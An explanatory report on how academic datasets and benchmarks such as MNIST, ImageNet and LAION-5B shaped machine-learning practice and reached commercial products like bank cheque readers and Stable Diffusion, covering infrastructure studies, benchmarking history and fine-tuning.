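# Research datasets as infrastructure for commercial AI: how academic data practices reach products

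## The claim that research datasets are infrastructure for commercial AI

A research dataset is a collection of data shared so that researchers can train machine-learning models on it or use it to compare models. Anyone can download most of the well-known ones. Companies that sell AI products hold far larger datasets, which they gather from users, buy or generate, and seldom share. *Bringing the People Back In*, a short workshop paper by Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), argues in one paragraph that the shared datasets matter to commercial products as well as to science.

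Public research datasets have been described as the "methodological backbone" of AI tools in industry. AI researchers move between universities and companies and bring their research into commercial products. Companies' own datasets are much larger than any public ones, but researchers see the differences as "merely changes in scale and rarely in kind".

The paragraph combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that deployed AI uses techniques developed on research datasets. The second is that these techniques reach products when researchers change employers and bring them along. The third concerns what researchers believe about company data. It leaves open whether they are right, although the remark that technology companies profit from the kind of data they collect as well as the amount hints at an answer.

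### From labelled photographs to a product

*Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) explained datasets to general readers with an example close to that of a program that decides whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. To build such a program, engineers collect photographs labeled with the right answer, called the training set, rather than writing rules about ears and muzzles. They run the photographs through a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

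The weights start out random, so the first guesses are no better than chance. After each batch of photographs, an algorithm measures the error, L, and calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which L would grow if a given weight w grew. It then changes each weight to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size, which usually reduces the error on that batch slightly. Training repeats this adjustment many times. The final weights hold whatever patterns in the photographs best separated cats from dogs, including patterns that nobody intended.

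A network that does well on its training photographs may have fitted only those pictures. Engineers therefore hold back a validation set to check progress during training and a test set for the final score. If every cat in the training set was indoors, the classifier may fail on a cat in a yard, and if the test set has no outdoor cats either, the test will not detect the failure. Standard practice assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer vision laboratories, reports that three of the founders of the modern field blame this assumption for failures on data unlike the training data.

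A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that many teams share. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how the field uses data, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) write that if a benchmark stands in for a practical use, its dataset has to be representative enough of what the system would meet in production. A benchmark of tidy web photographs of cats and dogs may meet that condition for a website but not for a doorbell camera.

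Suppose an animal shelter wants to tell forty dog breeds apart but has only a few thousand photographs. It can start with pretrained weights rather than random ones. Someone else has already trained these on a large collection of images, so they respond to edges, fur and the outlines of animals. The shelter then continues the training with its own photographs, which is called fine-tuning. The large collection is often ImageNet, a set of fourteen million labelled photographs that *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) calls a "foundation dataset". In that case, the shelter's program contains none of ImageNet's photographs, although its weights were first trained on them. Biases can also carry over. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, what a model learned from offensive images can persist after developers have replaced all the original categories with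 their own.

### What counts as infrastructure

Denton and colleagues use "infrastructure" in a wider sense than the everyday one of roads, pipes and cables. This sense comes from infrastructure studies, a field that grew out of work by Susan Leigh Star, Geoffrey Bowker and Karen Ruhleder, among others. It covers conceptual tools as well as material ones, so both a server and a habit of labelling can be infrastructure.

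The idea came partly from a disappointing project. In the early 1990s a team built the Worm Community System, a digital library and communication tool for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny transparent worm. Star and Ruhleder (1996), the project's ethnographers, report in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that they talked with more than a hundred of the biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most never signed on, and many drifted to the simpler tools of the early internet. The developers had set out to build infrastructure, but the system became infrastructure for only a few of the biologists.

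Star and Ruhleder concluded that one should ask when something is an infrastructure, and for whom. An earlier version of their paper, *Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1994), more bluntly called infrastructure "always a relation, never a thing". A cook relies on the water supply to make dinner without thinking about it, a plumber works on the same pipes, and a city planner treats them as a variable in an equation. Likewise, an engineer who loads a photo dataset with one line of code is in the cook's position, while someone who audits its labels is in the plumber's.

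The 1996 article lists eight features of infrastructure, and Denton and colleagues give a shorter list. Four features from the two lists matter most for datasets.

Infrastructure supports newer systems, which take over its strengths and limits. Star and Ruhleder give the example of optical fibres laid along old railway lines. ImageNet similarly takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that a psychologist began in the 1980s. Hanna and colleagues trace prejudiced labels in ImageNet to WordNet and note that the same categories appeared in several other public collections.

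People who use infrastructure stop noticing it. Newcomers to a trade learn its infrastructure as part of becoming members, as generations of typists learned the QWERTY keyboard. Researchers had long used OntoNotes, a collection of annotated English text, to train programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Paullada and colleagues recount that it was 2018 before a team reported how few female pronouns it contained. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle that keeps such problems out of sight. Benchmarks draw attention to differences between algorithms, so researchers document the algorithms carefully and the data poorly, which further lowers the standing of data work.

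Infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, because people then see what they had been relying on. This feature comes from Star and Ruhleder; Denton and colleagues leave it off their list, but Hutchinson and colleagues apply it to datasets. The clearest case is Tiny Images, a collection that MIT withdrew in 2020 after two researchers published an audit of it. They had found, among other things, pornographic images of women who had not consented to their use. A less obvious breakdown came a year earlier, when a team rebuilt ImageNet by following its published procedure and using images from the same period. The new dataset's statistical properties differed from the original's. Much of the difference came from how many annotators had to agree before a label counted, a setting that few users of the dataset had reason to think about.

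People make a dataset for a purpose. Denton and colleagues added this point, and their paper's critique rests on it, because people could have made the dataset differently. Hutchinson and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that a dataset is good or bad relative to the use its makers had in mind. For example, ImageNet allows one label per photograph, so a picture of a cat and a dog has to be labeled as one or the other. That may be tolerable in a research contest, but it is a problem for a product that has to count the animals in a room.

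Datasets fit the concept of infrastructure well, but nearly all of these examples come from research. Three of the four ways in which Denton and colleagues say datasets act as infrastructure also come from research: datasets determine what a model learns, serve as benchmarks, and act like a laboratory's model organism, such as the fruit fly, which is widely studied because it is cheap and readily available. Only the fourth involves industry. Something is infrastructure only in relation to those who use it, so a dataset that is infrastructure for university researchers may not be infrastructure for a company.

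The model organism is the most useful of these comparisons for thinking about industry, but it does not entirely support the argument it is used to make. It is meant as a warning that convenient specimens hide the complications of the real thing. But the worm in Star and Ruhleder's study was also a model organism, chosen for the Human Genome Initiative partly because tools and techniques developed on worms would be useful for humans. Methods can work well on things very different from those they were developed on. A company could owe its methods to ImageNet even if its own photographs looked nothing like ImageNet's, and researchers who applied those methods to the company's photographs would not necessarily be making a mistake.

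### What would count as evidence

*Bringing the People Back In*, a contribution to a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning, mainly proposed a research programme on the history of datasets. Five of its six authors worked at Google Research and so had a closer view of industry than most academics do, but the paper includes nothing from that experience. Its paragraph about industry has no product names, no figures for the number of researchers and no citations, although the paragraphs just before it, on benchmarks and model organisms, cite earlier work. The proposed programme would not have filled this gap directly. Its four questions concern how dataset makers explain their choices, how particular datasets came about, how some became authoritative, and how people in the main computer science centres work with data now, but not how a dataset gets into a product. When Hanna (2023) went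 over the four functions again in a set of slides, *Shifting the Frame*, the industry function took up a single line, next to the title of a 2017 paper about the effectiveness of large amounts of data.

The argument could still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, and each claim needs a different kind.

The most direct support for the claim about methods would be company documents showing that a product uses weights pretrained on a research dataset, or that engineers chose its design because of a benchmark result. Engdahl describes models from academic laboratories ending up in industrial applications on the other side of the world, but did most of the fieldwork in academic laboratories and lists this as a possible limitation. The study is therefore good evidence of how models leave a university but weaker evidence of what companies do with them. Hanna and colleagues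 suggest only that companies' internal datasets may repeat the flaws of the public ones. The claim would be weaker if companies turned out to develop their main techniques on their own data, or if techniques that perform best on research benchmarks regularly failed in products.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't stop the models already trained on it from working, whereas losing a bridge stops the traffic that used it. A model trained on Tiny Images before 2020 still ran after MIT took the images down, because a trained model runs on its weights, not the training images. The lack of disruption when a dataset is withdrawn is therefore poor evidence that no product depended on it.

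The claim about people is only partly easy to measure. Employment records and the affiliations on papers can show how many researchers move, and in which direction, but not whether a way of labelling or testing data moved with them. Testing that would require following particular practices into a company, ideally comparing teams that hired from universities with teams that did not. If both used the same practices, hiring would look less important. They might, because laboratories put models in public repositories, as Engdahl notes, and a company can download one without hiring anybody. Movement from companies to universities matters too. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017, and universities then adopted it.

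Testing the claim about what researchers believe would require surveys, interviews, or a close reading of what they write when they move from public to company data. A general enthusiasm for size is easy to find, but it doesn't settle the question, because someone can believe that more data helps and also that company data is different in kind. Hutchinson and colleagues complain that the field treats larger datasets as necessarily better, and Engdahl recounts the influence of a 2020 OpenAI paper which found that language models improved steadily with more data, larger networks and more computing. Some researchers plainly know that new data can differ in more than amount. The teams in Engdahl's study that adapted pretrained models to a new setting had to collect and label fresh examples and calibrate for different sensors, which would have been unnecessary if the new data differed only in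 amount.

Judging whether researchers are right requires comparing the data itself. Adding another ten million photographs from the same websites to the cat-and-dog classifier's dataset would make it larger. A record of which photographs each owner kept, shared or deleted would add information that no number of extra photographs could provide.

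## How shared datasets shaped academic data practice

Most of the academic data practices traced in this report took shape between about 1985 and 2012, when researchers settled on how to split data into training and test sets, how to score systems, and how to collect pictures from the web and pay strangers to label them. They picked up these habits from a few influential collections of speech, handwriting and photographs. Companies took part in developing the practices from the start.

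### The common task method

By the mid-1980s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had funded AI for two decades, mostly by giving a few laboratories large grants with few conditions. It had no good way to tell what the grants had achieved. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history drawing on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers, describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and instead watched grantees for signs of nervousness.

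Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, wrote in 1969 that it attracted money the way schemes for turning water into gasoline do. When the DARPA manager Allen Sears wanted to support speech recognition again in 1985, he had a small budget and needed to show a return. He proposed a competition in which teams would build systems to transcribe speech and DARPA would test them on recordings none of the teams had heard. The makers of the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first competition in 1987.

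Researchers call this arrangement the common task method. The organisers record many people speaking and have the speech transcribed. They give every team most of the recordings and transcripts as a training set and keep the rest back. Each team's system then transcribes the held-back recordings, and a referee compares the results with the correct transcripts. In DARPA's competitions the referee was usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

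The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "show me the morning flights to Boston" and the system writes "show me a morning flight Boston", it has replaced two of the seven words and dropped one, so its error rate is 3/7, or about 43%.

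Every team trains on the same recordings, so a better score is more likely to reflect a better method than better data. The test recordings are new, so a system can't succeed by memorising the training recordings. The result is a single number, which lets an official who knows no phonetics rank the teams. The statistician David Donoho, whose 2017 account made the method better known outside speech research, emphasised the referee, which scores entries automatically against data that the competitors never see. Good recordings cost more than most laboratories could afford, so in 1992 DARPA helped to found the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania to collect and distribute them. Its director, the linguist Mark Liberman, told Koch and Peterson that one colleague had complained that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again".

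If a system f receives n test examples, with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, its average error is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out when this average is a fair estimate of the error on all data of the same kind. The test examples must be numerous enough, be drawn independently from a single distribution, and have played no part in building the system. An organiser can easily make a test set large enough, but the other requirements proved harder to meet.

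Two teams entered the 1987 competition. One, at Carnegie Mellon University, had written rules about how language works. The other, from the company BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and picks the most probable sequence of words. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". The model won narrowly, and the next year, with five more teams competing, it won easily. According to Koch and Peterson, the scores settled a dispute that years of argument had not. The scoring was crude, though, because mishearing "the" counted as much as mishearing "Boston".

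Other fields soon wanted something similar. At the University of California, Irvine, a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets on a server for anyone to download. The habit of treating a dataset, with its fixed split into training and test data, as a benchmark dates from this period, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht. Downloading made it easier to compare systems, but researchers now held the test answers themselves, with no independent referee, and could try one version of a system after another until the score improved. In a later book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

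### MNIST and the cheque reader

NIST also distributed scans of digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It offered the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. The employees wrote more neatly, so a system could do well in training and badly on the test for reasons that had little to do with its design. Researchers at Bell Labs therefore assembled new sets of 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They drew half of each set from each group and made sure that no one's handwriting appeared in both sets. The result was MNIST, short for "modified NIST". Koch and Peterson date its introduction to 1993, although most researchers cite a 1998 paper from the same laboratory.

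Mixing office workers' and teenagers' handwriting made the test fairer by bringing it closer to the single distribution that the statistics require. But the test no longer measured how well a system trained only on office workers' handwriting could read teenagers'. A company selling a digit reader would have wanted that result, because it cannot train the system on its future customers' handwriting.

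The Bell Labs researchers knew this problem firsthand because they were building a digit reader to sell. In the 1998 paper, Yann LeCun and three colleagues compared methods on MNIST and described a system that finds and reads the amount on a bank cheque. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, had put the system into American banks in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day. The system's central component was a convolutional network, the same kind of network LeCun's group used for MNIST. Such a network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it falls.

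The cheque reader's training data and scoring differed from MNIST's, however. Its network learned from about 500,000 images of characters from various sources, including printed and handwritten characters, and letters as well as digits. On MNIST, a system must classify every image and is scored only on its error rate. The cheque reader could also decline to answer, because a bank can pass a difficult cheque to a clerk, whereas a wrong amount is expensive. In a test on 646 business cheques, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. The developers thought such a system became worth buying when it read 50% correctly and misread 1%.

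People often give cheque reading as their first example of a benchmark method in commercial use. It does show one method working in both settings, but it is weaker evidence that a research dataset led to a product. The same people, working for a company, produced the dataset and the product within a few years of each other. The two projects shared a network design, and LeCun's group had already built its first network of this kind in 1989, before MNIST existed.

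MNIST became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning and eventually too easy to be useful. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits. With a new test set of the same size, that count would vary by three or four by chance alone (√13 ≈ 3.6), so a method that makes 11 mistakes is not clearly better than one that makes 13.

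### The construction of ImageNet

ImageNet, which a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published in 2009, was far larger than earlier collections, so its makers had to find cheap ways to build it. They took their categories from WordNet, which groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "miniature schnauzer" falls under "dog". They then entered the words for each category into search engines and downloaded the pictures. The people in those pictures generally had no say. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a work on the ethics of such collections, describes a field that depends on millions of images of people, many of whom neither knew about this use nor consented to it.

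Search results contain many mistakes, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. At least ten workers looked at each image, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, and the team discarded duplicates and images the workers disagreed on. Koch and Peterson note that Mechanical Turk let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some later regretted, and doubt that a university could have afforded the project otherwise.

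This procedure affected what the labels mean, because workers confirmed whether a particular object was in a photograph rather than naming what they saw. If a search for "stapler" returned a photograph of a crowded desk, workers could truthfully confirm that it contained a stapler, and the photograph would then be labeled only as a stapler. Paullada and colleagues describe this problem and add that workers became worse at rejecting unsuitable pictures because the search had already suggested an answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite one estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. Discarding the images on which workers disagreed also removed some of the ambiguous scenes that a camera in ordinary use would record.

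A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 turned the collection into a benchmark. It used about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, which the organisers drew largely at random from more than 5,000 before adding 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. Because each photograph had only one label, the organisers allowed each system five guesses and counted an error only if none matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while five sensible descriptions of a dog in a street might count as an error.

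In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, which became known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and fell to 3.57% by 2015. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) records that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later named AlexNet as the catalyst of the turn to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

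Koch and Peterson call AlexNet nearly identical to LeCun's 1989 network, but with 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. The Toronto team could train such a large network because it had ImageNet's labelled photographs and used graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. The design had come from a telephone company's laboratory and been used in banks. Years later it won an academic contest, and technology companies then took it up again.

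### What dataset makers have in common

ImageNet's makers worked much as other dataset makers in computer vision did. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton, examined how computer vision researchers describe the datasets they make. From a corpus of 487 datasets, the three chose 113 and read the 114 publications that introduced them. They concluded that dataset makers tend to value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over acknowledging their own standpoint, and model work over data work.

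ImageNet reflects each of these preferences. Quick clicks by many workers are efficient, and a general collection of nouns and pictures appears to suit any purpose. Agreement among ten workers looks impartial, though ten others might have agreed on something else. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet by some of the same researchers, similarly finds an assumption that more data is better and a habit of keeping the labour behind the data out of sight.

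Publications are imperfect evidence of how people worked. A team may have labelled its images very carefully but used its limited pages to describe the network. The omission still matters to later users, because an engineer deciding whether a dataset suits a product has only the published description to go on. If the paper omits who labelled the images and under what instructions, the engineer can't easily find out.

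Many researchers also reuse datasets they did not make. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with Papers With Code, a website that catalogues machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. Across 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half. The study credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it.

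To measure how concentrated dataset use was within each task, Koch and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄). They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median for a task was 0.60. A task with four datasets would reach that figure if researchers used one of them 70 times and each of the others 10 times. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language research.

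Researchers often borrow datasets made for other tasks, even when they have their own. Borrowed datasets made up at least 71.9% of dataset use in half of the fields within computer vision, but less than 27.4% in half of the fields within language research. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their systems on a dataset made for that purpose. Yet in most fields, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed. They kept returning to familiar datasets partly because a good score on one that reviewers recognise is easier to publish.

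Papers With Code depends heavily on volunteers and covers papers from before 2015 poorly. It also counts papers, not products, so Koch and colleagues can show that research relies on a few datasets but not that commercial AI does. Their results complicate the idea that universities supply industry. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government had fully funded four of the eight most used datasets. Koch and Peterson, summarising the same work, write that companies and elite universities together produce most of the field's benchmarks. Some of the research datasets that Denton and colleagues describe as infrastructure for industry therefore came from industry itself.

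### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a monoculture, which advances one approach very efficiently and does little with others. They estimated how many papers on five families of methods appeared at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other families stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field.

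They attribute this to researchers' incentives. Someone who needs a record score to publish does best to slightly adjust the current best-scoring method. After 2012 that method was nearly always a neural network, and the surest adjustment was to make it larger and train it on more data. Researchers also paid less attention to qualities that accuracy doesn't measure. Machine-learning papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, adds that the use of large networks and the reliance on scores reinforced each other, because large networks are hard to explain and reviewers had little except the score to judge them by.

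The move to larger networks also favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. Ken Harper, a vice president at Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, told Koch and Peterson that everyone used the same modelling technology and that the difference was in the data. Shared benchmarks and published methods had made the technology available to everyone, but a company could still keep its data private.

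Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone were not enough to produce a monoculture. Researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years before AlexNet, and several families of methods were popular at different times during that period. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to small datasets and slow computers, which kept the families about equally accurate, and to journals and theorists that judged work on more than accuracy. The field narrowed only when one family could use far more data and computing power than the others. Counting papers also can't show whether the neglected methods would have achieved more with the same attention.

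Shared tests have more than once made researchers accept a method that most of them disliked. This happened with the hidden Markov model in 1987, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that it also happened with deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, he says that neural networks carried considerable stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. Without ImageNet, he thinks, this change might have taken many more years or never happened.

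There is also good evidence that the progress was real and not just the result of researchers fitting their methods to one test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt ImageNet, found that existing models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but the better models still did better. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other sets of photographs and found that they ranked in almost the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who review these experiments, also cite a test in which six well-known methods were trained from scratch on a different collection, called ImageNot, and brought similar gains. They conclude that ImageNet ranks methods reliably for many kinds of image classification, although small changes to the pictures can still make accuracy fall sharply.

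These experiments do not answer the worry about monoculture, because a benchmark ranks only methods that someone has built, and it can rank those correctly even if promising alternatives are never developed. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, accepts that benchmarks have brought progress but objects that small groups without large computers struggle to get simple ideas published.

The experiments are more useful for judging what a company could reasonably take from ImageNet. In 2012 an engineer had good reason to prefer AlexNet to its rivals for sorting a firm's own photographs, but no reason to expect the 15.3% error rate it achieved on ImageNet. The engineer would have had to label some of the firm's photographs to measure the error rate on them.

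## How research data gets inside a product

An engineer who adopted AlexNet's design in 2012 used a method from ImageNet research but not its photographs. Companies often rely on the data as well. They may train a product on a research dataset, start from weights that someone else trained on it, or use a newer dataset that another team built from it.

### Three technical routes

In direct training, a company downloads the dataset and trains a model on it, which produces a file of weights. As long as the company keeps the data, its engineers can search the examples, remove some and train again. Anyone who receives only the weights can't list the training examples, or tell which ones the company filtered out and how often it used the rest.

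A company that fine-tunes a model starts from downloaded weights and its own examples, so its engineers may never see the research photographs the model was first trained on. They know which dataset was used if the publisher of the weights named it, but they can't tell from the weights who appeared in the photographs or what instructions the annotators followed.

The remaining route is for the company to train on a derived dataset, which someone has made by cropping, filtering, relabelling or merging an earlier collection and published under a new name. The new dataset keeps the examples in some form but may lack the original documentation, conditions of use and any later warnings. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference between 2021 and 2023. In 136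 of them, or 57%, the researchers had used data that someone else had already recorded, and they often left out how they had selected and cleaned it. That figure includes data newly scraped from websites as well as reused datasets, so it overstates how common derived datasets are.

A single product can involve all of this. For example, a company might fine-tune weights that a stranger trained on a cleaned-up copy of a dataset whose makers have since withdrawn it.

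### Starting from someone else's weights

Fine-tuning is the route on which research data is hardest to see, and a little algebra shows why. Let w_R be the weights that training on a research dataset R produced. The company sets its starting weights w₀ equal to w_R. It then makes the usual small adjustments, but measures the error, L_C, on its own data:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L_C(wₜ)

Here ∇L_C is the list of rates at which the error would grow with each weight, and η is the step size. After T steps the company has

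w_T = w_R − η[∇L_C(w₀) + ∇L_C(w₁) + … + ∇L_C(w_{T−1})]

The dataset R does not appear on the right-hand side, so the company could carry out every step without ever having a copy. But w_R is the first term, and it also affects the terms in the brackets, because the company computes its first gradient at w_R and each later one at a point it reached from there.

How much of w_R remains after the company's training depends on the company's data. Suppose the network has one weight, which research training left at 2, and its error on the company's data is ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. If η is 0.1, each step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 10. The weight reaches about 7.2 after 10 steps and 9.96 after 50, by which point the research data has almost no influence on it. If the network also has a second weight that doesn't affect the error on the company's data, that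 weight's gradient is always zero, so it keeps the value research training gave it however long the company trains.

Many weights in real networks fall between these extremes. The animal shelter in the earlier example has only photographs of dogs, so fine-tuning does little to correct what its network learned from ImageNet about wheels or human faces. Engineers also often freeze some of a network's weights, leaving them unchanged during fine-tuning to save computation.

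Companies with plenty of labelled data may not need the research weights. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook trained object detectors from random weights and matched the accuracy of detectors pre-trained on ImageNet, although the training took longer. With only 1,000 training images, the detectors trained from random weights were much less accurate. Research weights therefore mostly save a large company training time, while the shelter comes closer to needing them.

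Gaps in the original data carry over too. OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data for an image generator called GLIDE, and the model it released couldn't draw people. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced a huge public collection of captioned images, describes fine-tuning GLIDE on about 25 million of those images to restore the ability. The fine-tuned model also produced watermarks, the ownership marks that picture agencies print across photographs. The researchers fine-tuned it again on roughly a million images from several datasets and saw fewer watermarks. In this case a company's weights went to outside researchers, but training data has the same effect when weights go from researchers to a company.

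### The web archive behind both kinds of dataset

The best-known public datasets for training image generators and language models both start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download. In 2007, Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit that runs it, after several years at Google. He worried that Google's store of data would give it a monopoly on innovation, and wanted smaller companies and researchers to have something similar. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study based partly on interviews with the staff, reports that Common Crawl had three employees and more than 9.5 petabytes of data. For most of its history, its users were mainly researchers in various fields.

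The archive is a sample of the web, and how the crawler chooses pages affects everything built on it. Each monthly crawl takes three to five billion addresses from a much larger list. The software ranks websites by harmonic centrality, H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), where d(y, x) is the fewest links needed to get from site y to site x. If three sites link directly to a site and four more reach it in two steps, it scores 3 + 4/2 = 5. The crawl includes more pages from high-scoring sites, so communities that few others link to are less likely to appear. The crawler also runs from the United States, which favours English pages, and some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block it.

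Common Crawl's staff remove spam but leave in material such as hate speech, because someone may want to study it. Baack reports that AI developers therefore never train on the raw archive. They filter it first, or use a version someone else has filtered.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

LAION-5B is one such filtered version, made for images. LAION is a German nonprofit whose volunteers organised the project on a public chat server. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but not the 400 million captioned pictures used to train it. LAION's volunteers wanted a public collection large enough to train models like CLIP.

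Common Crawl stores few images, but its pages contain the addresses of billions of them. LAION's software searched the pages' code for images with alt text, written descriptions that screen readers can read aloud to blind visitors. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures. The software discarded those with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, then used CLIP to decide which of the rest to keep.

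CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and a text into another list, v, of the same length. OpenAI trained it so that the lists for a matching picture and caption point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, u·v/(|u||v|), is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION dropped image-text pairs with English captions if their similarity was below 0.28, and all other pairs if it was below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no clear language, often the name of a product or place. Unlike ImageNet's makers, who had paid online workers to check their images, LAION hired no one to do so.

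OpenAI's undisclosed training images thus helped determine what went into a public research dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily assess the resulting bias, because nobody outside OpenAI can examine CLIP's training data. They also cite an audit of an earlier LAION dataset, which found cases where CLIP scored a malicious caption higher than a harmless one. The dataset's reliance on a company's model reverses the relationship Denton and colleagues described, in which research data serves as infrastructure for industry.

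LAION-5B contains image addresses and captions, with scores for image-caption similarity, watermarks and sexual content, but not the images. Anyone training on it must download the images from their original websites. Two companies that do this a year apart will get somewhat different collections, because pages disappear and LAION keeps no archive of the images.

Most of the money came from industry. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and Stability AI, a start-up, sponsored the work, and the volunteers were unpaid. A publicly funded German supercomputing centre supplied computing time for test models. The paper advises academic use only and states that the dataset as it stood should "under no circumstance" be used to put a model into production.

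Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, its image generator, in August 2022. The LAION-5B paper came out two months later and gives the model as an example of what the dataset can do, along with its training schedule:

| Pictures used | Resolution | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| English-caption subset | 256 × 256 | 237,000 |
| High-resolution subset | 512 × 512 | 194,000 |
| Subset chosen for attractive pictures | 512 × 512 | 515,000 |
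| Same subset, with a tenth of captions hidden | 512 × 512 | 390,000 |

About two-thirds of the training steps used pictures that LAION had selected as attractive. LAION selected them by applying a simple scoring formula to the output of OpenAI's CLIP, so CLIP influenced the selection a second time. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, two later generations of Stable Diffusion were also trained on subsets of LAION-5B.

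This is an unusually well-documented case of direct training on a research dataset for a commercial release. The process discarded most of the information in the dataset. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes expert evidence from an English copyright case that LAION-5B takes up around 220 terabytes once downloaded, while the weights of the early Stable Diffusion models fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. Even if one counts only the English subset, the file has room for about one and a half bytes per picture, or less than two letters of plain text.

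The expert concluded that the weights can't contain all the training images. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that they store none of the claimant's works. But an average of one and a half bytes per image doesn't rule out the model memorizing some images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred training images almost exactly, concentrating on images that appeared many times in the training data.

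Other companies could then build on the weights without using LAION's list. DeviantArt, a website for artists, sells an image generator called DreamUp that runs on Stable Diffusion. EVOX Productions, a car-photography company that is suing both firms, quotes DeviantArt's technology chief in its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) as saying that DeviantArt did no fine-tuning. That would make T equal to zero and w_T equal to w_R in the formula above.

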